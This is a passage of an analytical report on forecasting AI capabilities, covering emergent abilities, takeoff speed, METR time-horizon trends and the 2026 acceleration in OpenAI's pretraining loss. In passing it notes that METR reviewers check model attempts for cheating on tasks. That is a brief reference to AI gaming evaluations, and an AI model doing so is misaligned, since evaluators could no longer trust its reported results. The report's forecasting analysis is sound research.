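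Forecasts can also improve when they use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss and the same mix of training data have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and sometimes models with lower loss score worse.

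In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the best answer so far to Wei's challenge. They studied a family of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models scored close to zero until 10^22 operations, and the largest scored 25.9%. By the 2022 definition, this pattern is an emergent ability.

The researchers made the problems easier by giving the models help. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or a solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With enough help, even the small models scored above zero. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help and with training compute, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and then set the help to zero to estimate scores without it. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 operations,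 a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they predicted the largest model's score to within three points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

This is good evidence that some jumps are predictable even when the ordinary scores of small models show no sign of them. But the method needs a worked solution or a stronger model, and the three-point forecast used a stronger model that could see the solution. A developer could use it to estimate when a model will be able to carry out a known type of cyberattack. It would be much harder to use for a kind of research that no person or machine has yet done.

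### Does "mirage" mean that there will be plenty of time?

Andrew Ng's DeepLearning.AI column *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* uses the mirage argument to predict that AI's abilities, including harmful ones, will grow gradually. Ng expects people to have "plenty of time" to spot problems as long as they keep testing and monitoring their systems. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) draws a similar conclusion about AGI and quotes Schaeffer as saying "we should be able to see it coming".

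One problem is that changing the metric doesn't change what counts as success in the world. A proof with a false step is invalid, and an exploit that gets through four of a system's five defences doesn't give the attacker access. For tasks like these, all-or-nothing scoring reflects the consequences correctly, while a smooth metric measures progress that doesn't have consequences yet. Jumps can also recur as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 30-step task 74% of the time, but a 300-step task only 5% of the time. If its reliability per step rises to 99.9%, its success rate on the 300-step task jumps to 74%.

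Real work often doesn't require getting every token right the first time. Models can notice and correct their own mistakes, and a report with one wrong figure is still useful. When failure does little harm and success is easy to check, a model can also try again. With 50 independent attempts, the model in the table that gets each token right 90% of the time would produce at least one correct answer 89% of the time, compared with 4% for a single attempt. But retries mostly move the jump to a lower per-token accuracy. At 80% per token, 50 attempts would produce a correct answer only 6% of the time, so the steep rise now lies between 80% and 90%.

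The larger problem is that "gradual" in the mirage argument refers to model size, while "plenty of time" refers to the calendar. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted scores against the number of parameters. Their results would be the same whether developers took ten years or ten weeks to get from the smallest model to the largest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan for Google DeepMind, assumes that there will be no large jumps in general ability when inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. But it assumes no limit on how fast ability grows in calendar time, because AI might speed up its own development.

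Ng has better support for the claim that people who follow a field closely are less surprised than everyone else. The public was astonished in 2016 when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but Go programs had been improving for years. Such gradual improvement is a useful warning only if someone is measuring the right thing, knows how it relates to the ability that matters, and has time to act. The mirage argument doesn't show that any of these conditions will be met. The inference from "mirage" to "no sudden takeoff" fails because it assumes that progress will be slow enough to respond to, which is the point in dispute.

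### Does a real jump mean a hard takeoff?

Some people have taken the emergence results as support for the opposite view. The LessWrong user aog had argued against the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence and cause a hard takeoff. In a later post, aog says that the 2022 paper doesn't settle that debate but is strong evidence that language models often have surprising jumps in ability. This is a fair reading of the paper, but treating the jumps as evidence that takeoff will be sudden repeats the mistake about time in Ng's column.

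How long a jump takes depends on how fast effective compute grows, as it does for a fall in loss. Suppose that raising the chance of a correct token from 0.90 to 0.99 takes a hundred times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the model's success rate on 30-token answers rises from 4% to 74% over two years. If it grows tenfold a month, the same rise takes two months. The table also applies these two growth rates, both assumed for illustration, to some of the reported jumps.

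| Jump | Increase in compute | Tenfold growth a year | Tenfold growth a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-token answers, from 4% to 74% | 100-fold (assumed) | 2 years | 2 months |
| MMLU, from guessing to well above it | 30- to 50-fold | 18 to 20 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| GSM8K, from near zero to 25.9% | 10-fold | 1 year | 1 month |
| Word in Context, from chance to above it | 8-fold | 11 months | 4 weeks |

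The jump on Word in Context took about two years, from GPT-3 in 2020 to PaLM in 2022. It looks sudden on the chart because the chart covers many orders of magnitude of compute, so an eightfold increase takes up little of its width. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data might lower the compute needed for an ability, so the ability could arrive sooner than growth in compute alone would suggest.

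A jump can still seem sudden to users, because they see only finished models. If a developer releases one model at the bottom of the steep part of the curve and the next at the top, everyone outside the company sees the whole rise on one day. How abrupt the rise seems depends on how far apart the releases are.

The reported jumps are also in single abilities. If a thousand abilities each appear suddenly, but at different amounts of compute, overall ability can still rise smoothly. A hard takeoff would require many abilities to jump together, or one ability that quickly improves the others once it appears. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, but sudden gains in addition or on exam questions are not evidence for or against its having that effect. Even if emergence is real, a hard takeoff does not follow either without assuming that one jump would set off rapid improvement in everything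 else, which is most of what the argument is supposed to establish.

### How often does technology jump?

Another way to estimate the chance of a sudden takeoff is to look at how often other technologies have made large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020) examines 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the brightness of lamps and the power of explosives. It identifies ten events that clearly broke from an earlier trend and delivered more than a century of progress at once. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat that share as a rough upper bound for technology in general. They found no jump of even ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network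 AlexNet won a major competition in 2012.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the average rate of these large, clear jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance for any given trend over the next decade. Anyone who predicts a century-sized jump on a particular measure of AI therefore needs a specific reason. But a jump on at least one of many measures is much more likely. If fifty independent trends each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one jump would be about 40%.

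Several of the historical jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend in crossing speeds, but it could fly only a short distance. Aircraft kept getting faster and flying further, and when two pilots crossed without stopping in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Crossing the ocean is a real-world case of all-or-nothing scoring, because an aircraft that gets nine-tenths of the way has not crossed. Grace finds a similar pattern with intercontinental missiles, and notes that someone watching the trends in rocket speed and range could have seen that jump coming.

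The low base rate is much weaker evidence about how fast a takeoff would be, since continuous progress can also be fast. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would multiply them by ten billion, taking a five-hour horizon to more than five million years. AI could far exceed human ability without a jump that large.

The base rate also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts accepts that AI that improves AI might not produce a strict discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last, even if the result looked like one to people living through it. It doubts an explosion because feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Testing that doubt requires evidence about AI research itself.

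For takeoff, historical changes in the rate of progress may be more relevant than sudden jumps. Grace counts a fairly sharp change in rate at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the maximum intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until around the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. Intensity therefore went from doubling about every 140 years to doubling about every 13 months. The earlier data were too unclear for Grace to count a definite discontinuity at the start of the faster growth.

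## How far can a benchmark trend be extended?

A forecast that extended the early trend in artificial light would have been badly wrong after the 1940s. Extending a benchmark trend in AI carries the same risk. Forecasters often use METR's time horizon for this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

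### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

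The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say that people typically made about four attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then has each model attempt every task six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

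ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%, which gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. However, both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) warns in a note on the method's limitations that this curve has only two parameters to fit both easy and hard tasks, so a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

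Even at a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported METR's original doubling time of seven months and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. By August 2025 the trend looked faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the LessWrong user ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

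METR published its latest figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. One scenario in *METR Time Horizons* had the trend slowing to its original seven-month doubling by the end of 2026, but there is no sign of that so far.

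### How solid are the measurements?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this by replacing the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitting it to the results of all 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

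They checked the new curve by fitting it to some families of related tasks and predicting the results on others. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same answer, so the flat stretch barely changes the recent doubling time. But it makes the long-run trend harder to interpret, because GPT-4, at about four minutes, was in the middle of that stretch, where longer horizons required little added ability.

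The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times instead. METR treats these times as exact, even though many come from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess, and it leaves out failed attempts. Allowing for these problems changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

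The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which ErnestScribbler suggests could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The measured times for long tasks would then be shorter than a typical professional would need. That would make recent models' horizons too low compared with older ones, and the true trend would be even steeper. METR hasn't released the data needed to test this.

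Measuring the best models is also becoming more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives several reasons. METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the very long ones take people. The best models also succeed at nearly every task in the suite, so the few remaining failures have a large effect on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

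Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of those horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks fix only part of the measurement problem, because no program can mark a new research direction as right or wrong.

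### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

METR fits an exponential because it describes the past better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). It rejects an S-curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

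Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, objected that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the last, fell on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models released on either side of that date were o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes. If the curve passed close to them, it would level off at between three and four hours. METR's measurements went well past that:

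| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

METR had published the figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date, but Ge and colleagues didn't include that model. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling, and a 40-hour work week is at least ten times that ceiling. METR changed its tasks along the way, but that can't explain a gap this large, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the January suite, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals.

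The sigmoid looked convincing partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared error in ordinary units of time. Missing a recent model's horizon by an hour counted 3,600 times as much as missing an old one's by a minute, so the last few models largely determined the curve, and over a few months even an exponential looks nearly straight. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. The squared error in ordinary units was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to METR.

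They also offered a more interesting model, in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that the product of several S-curves that take off one after another can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. On this view, an exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop. The fitted model put reasoning's inflection point in June 2026 and had horizons falling behind METR's trend from July. Growth through the autumn counts against those dates but doesn't refute the general idea, since reasoning may have had more room to improve than the fit implied, or another breakthrough may have kept the growth going.

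Ge and colleagues are also right that past data can't rule out a plateau. Here are three made-up trends that all start at one hour and at first double about every four months:

| Years from start | Levels off at 1,000 hours | Steady doubling | Gradually speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 hours | 8 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 2 | 60 hours | 64 hours | 82 hours |
| 3 | 339 hours | 512 hours | 898 hours |
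| 4 | 804 hours | 4,096 hours | 11,113 hours |

After two years, the highest of the three figures is less than one and a half times the lowest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12, so nobody could tell the three apart. Two years later, they differ by a factor of 14. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss found the same problem in METR's real data, where four reasonable models fit the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

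A better test of a curve is how well it predicts data that arrived later. The exponential has done better than the sigmoid on this test, but not especially well. Extending the seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about five and a half hours for September 2026, roughly a seventh of the measured horizon. Cotra did better over a shorter period. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She had allowed for some recent acceleration, but by March she already thought her forecast was much too low. Because both forecasts were too low, the faster recent trend should be taken seriously, but these errors don't justify assuming that it will last for years.

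### Whether progress is accelerating depends on the vertical axis

Suppose a company releases a model every six months and the horizon doubles each time. The last column below gives each model's success rate on two-hour tasks, assuming success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5.

| Model | Horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
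| First | 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 4 hours | 1 | 64% |
| Third | 8 hours | 2 | 76% |
| Fourth | 16 hours | 3 | 84% |

Progress across the same four models can correctly be described as accelerating, steady or slowing, depending on the measure. It is accelerating in hours, because the gains are 2, 4 and 8 hours. It is steady when measured in doublings, and slowing when measured by success on two-hour tasks.

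To say that AI itself is accelerating, we would need a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI, because every measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. For example, every doubling has the same height on METR's chart, but a doubling in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes takes less improvement than a doubling elsewhere.

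Changing the definition of the horizon can also change its growth rate. METR uses the task length at which a model has an even chance of success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months over a period when METR's doubled every 6.8 months. The two results are compatible because they measure different things.

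Index points have the same problem. In the family of statistical models behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a point typically stands for a fixed change in the odds of success on the tests, but points aren't necessarily equally hard to gain. If we stretched the top half of the scale and adjusted the formula that converts scores into odds, we could fit the test results exactly as well. The AI models would keep the same ranking, but a steady trend could become an accelerating one.

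Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting a specific event. The forecast "Models will complete half of METR's 100-hour tasks by next summer" is right or wrong regardless of the chart's scale. But the choice of scale still affects how a forecaster arrives at the date.

### Did higher running costs buy the trend?

METR limits how much text a model can generate on a task, then checks whether the limit was too tight. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the chart leaves out how much each attempt cost. If developers had lengthened time horizons mainly by spending more on each attempt, the trend would slow once further increases became too expensive.

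A rising cost per attempt wouldn't be enough to show that a longer horizon has little commercial use, because the tasks are getting longer too. Suppose a model spends $10 on a task for which a person would charge $100. A year later its horizon is ten times as long, an attempt costs $100, and a person would charge $1,000. Spending has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. If an attempt cost $2,000 instead, the longer horizon would be real but of little commercial use. A better measure is the AI's cost, including failed attempts, for each hour the work would take a person.

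Falling prices make a hard limit less likely. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the $2,000 attempt would cost about $220 a year later. Extra spending could therefore bring a horizon forward by a year or so, and the horizon would not stay unaffordable. But falling prices don't show how much of the past trend came from higher spending. Testing that would require plotting the longest tasks that models can complete for, say, a tenth of what a person would charge. If that line rose as fast as METR's, higher spending could not be the main explanation for the trend.

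### Months-long research projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Their calculation uses a doubling time of about three months since 2024 and extends that trend until the horizon reaches several months of expert work.

The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and extends it by 21 months, counting 170 hours as a month of work. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of about 5.5, the same as for GPT-5.

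| Doubling time | 50% horizon in mid-2028 | 80% horizon in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months of work | 5.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 13 months | 2.5 months |
| 7 months | 2 months | 1.5 weeks |

To reach the forecast horizon of three months of work at 50% success, horizons would have to double at least every 5.7 months. Growth could slow considerably from its current pace and still meet that rate. A tenfold overestimate of today's horizon would matter more, delaying the date by about a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

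The forecast also assumes that tasks keep getting harder for AI at the same rate as they get longer. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the roughly straight line should continue beyond that. Months-long tasks could turn out to be much harder than the line suggests, perhaps because early mistakes compound, or not much harder at all. This will be difficult to check, because timing four people on one three-month task takes a year of skilled work, and a suite of 50 such tasks would take 50 years. METR can't avoid this by joining short tasks together, because a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks.

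A three-month horizon also would not mean that models could automate three-month research projects. A 50% chance of success may be enough if a company can easily tell good results from bad ones, but checking months of research can be slow. METR times people who are new to a task, so a project that takes an experienced researcher three months might count as considerably longer on METR's scale. Most of the tasks have a clear goal and an automatic score, while a research project also involves deciding what is worth doing, and models are still weak at this on METR's judgment tasks.

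The mid-2028 extrapolation therefore depends on further assumptions. The claim about horizons holds only if growth slows only somewhat, if at all, which is plausible, and if longer tasks get harder in the same way as shorter ones, which nobody has tested. The claim about research projects also requires success on METR's tasks to carry over to real research. Even if all these assumptions hold, the extrapolation gives a timeline, not a takeoff speed, because extending the line means assuming that automated research doesn't change the pace of progress.

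## What does the faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 show?

Pretraining loss is one of the first places to look for signs that AI is already speeding up its own development, because better training methods for base models lower it directly. In OpenAI's figures, the loss starts to fall much faster in early 2026. There is enough evidence to conclude that base models began to improve faster. People have also taken the change to mean that AI's ability improved seven times faster, or that AI itself caused the change, but those claims need different evidence, and there isn't enough of it.

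### The bend in OpenAI's data

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on internal OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The long flat stretch after GPT-4 ended with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8.

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted a line with one bend. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Their chart also shows a newer, unreleased OpenAI model, which they left out of the fit.

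The figure of 7.1 is imprecise. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Only a handful of models come after the bend. Some of the 13 models also seem to share a base model, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses. If so, the sample contains fewer than 13 independent data points.

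The earlier slope averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out more than a year later. If the series started with GPT-4, the first slope would be flatter and the ratio even larger. A line with one bend also makes a gradual change look sudden, so the faster fall did not necessarily begin in February 2026.

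### How much compute the new slope would need

The scaling law from earlier, L = E + A × C^(−α), can turn a fall in loss into growth in effective compute. If the loss goes from L₁ to L₂, effective compute must have grown by a factor of

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor E or the exponent α for this code, so the table shows results for several values. The results are based on an assumed loss of 0.88 at the bend, which would fall to about 0.76 nine months later.

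| Assumed exponent and floor | Growth in effective compute before the bend | Growth after the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no floor | 1.6-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
| 0.15, floor of 0.3 | 1.3-fold a year | 8-fold a year |
| 0.15, floor of 0.5 | 1.5-fold a year | 34-fold a year |
| 0.15, floor of 0.6 | 1.7-fold a year | 230-fold a year |

Most of the figures in the last column are startling, but so are the ones before the bend. AI companies were buying far more chips every year and improving their algorithms, so we would expect effective compute to grow by much more than 30–70% a year. The slow growth suggests that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

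The change looks much less dramatic when averaged over the whole period. Under the same assumptions, a fall in loss from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in autumn 2026 requires effective compute to grow about 1.7- to 3.5-fold a year. A company could plausibly manage that with larger computers and ordinary research. The slow progress before 2026 therefore needs explaining as much as the faster progress that year.

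### Could the measurement have produced the bend?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. Companies have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the models' loss on code could have fallen faster than their loss on other text. If this explained the bend, the same models would show a smaller bend, or none, on ordinary prose.

There is some indirect evidence against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on web text, code and miscellaneous data. All of the text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. But none of the models was OpenAI's, and losses on code and prose can correlate across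 19 models even if one company's code loss fell unusually fast for a few months.

OpenAI changed the tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, nearly two years before the bend, so the change can't explain the timing. But it could have exaggerated the contrast. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.903 would be equivalent to about 0.858 on GPT-4's scale. The chart would then leave out most of the improvement between the two models, and correcting it might lower the ratio from seven to around four.

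OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. This affects the height of the curve more than its shape, because every model predicts the same text. The shape would still be wrong if the sample contained a lot of the kinds of code that newer models are best at.

Companies can also change the loss by changing the training objective. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) mentions training a model to predict several tokens at once. It also gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. In both cases, the loss could make a model look worse than it is. To create OpenAI's bend, a change in early 2026 would have had to make several successive models look better than they were, by about 0.1 in total, and nobody has identified such a change.

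### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's own loss curve provides a partial check. Kaplan published it on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. It runs from the first Claude model, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors.

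According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own code. Even the shapes should be compared carefully, because the choice of test code also affects how steeply a curve falls. If half the tokens in one company's test were so routine that every model predicted them perfectly, the loss and its yearly fall would both be half as large as on the remaining tokens alone, even though the models were the same. It therefore makes more sense to compare each company's pace with its own earlier pace than to compare a fall of 0.1 at OpenAI with a fall of 0.1 at Anthropic.

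OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026, at least at predicting code. Measurement problems could shrink the ratio considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a change of this size. The only other evidence of an industry-wide acceleration is Anthropic's weaker one, and establishing it would require more companies to publish their losses.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

A faster fall in loss might bring a faster rise in ability. On the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored about 9 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was about 0.027 lower. If further reductions in loss raised the score at the same rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 50 points a year.

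Scores kept rising at the earlier pace of about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 the following June. METR says the trend in its own pooled measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), didn't change at that time either.

Ability had already begun to improve faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also improved with little change in loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

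In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest why the trends in loss and ability might bend at different times. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length, try different approaches and correct mistakes. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores even if the base model hardly changes. The tests in both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect this progress, while pretraining loss does not. The balance between better use of output tokens and better base models has varied across OpenAI's models.

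Ivanov's results are consistent with this. The best open-weight score on Epoch's index rose by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed pretraining loss, open-weight models' scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as much (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). This suggests that much of the recent progress in ability came from something other than better prediction, though proprietary models may differ.

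METR's explanation is incomplete. If base models began contributing more to ability in 2026 and total progress kept its old pace, the contribution from better use of tokens must have shrunk at about the same time. This could have happened if, for instance, OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining. But METR presents its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

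Part of the mismatch might come from comparing one company with an entire industry. The trend in Epoch's index follows whichever company has the best model. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, that Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025, and that Anthropic has since taken the lead. A sudden improvement in OpenAI's base models could leave the industry trend unchanged if it mostly helped OpenAI keep up with its competitors.

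Pretraining loss fell seven times faster in 2026 than before, but the claim that ability also improved seven times faster does not hold. The two indices built to measure ability show no such change. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it, so a person whose reaction time starts improving seven times faster is not gaining intelligence seven times faster.

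### A backlog, bigger runs or AI's help?

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for the previous two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply those years' human research and a stock of computing power it had been unable to use for pretraining.

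The schedule is plausible. gw estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 came five to six months after Spud and that the largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves time for a few overlapping steps up in scale. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" rather than a certainty, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a case where companies agree to a limit on loss but keep discovering better algorithms. The unused discoveries would pile up, and a company that later broke the limit could improve very quickly until it was roughly back on its original trend. A technical failure in pretraining could create the same kind of backlog.

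Scale alone might even be enough, without any new algorithms. The explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss at other companies | Loss over the next year or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sped up research | New models fall below the old curve | Falls faster wherever AI helps as much | Keeps falling fast, perhaps faster still |
| A backlog of human research | New models fall below the old curve | Need not change | Slows once the backlog runs out |
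| Catching up on scale | New models stay on the old curve | Need not change | Slows to the pace at which compute grows |
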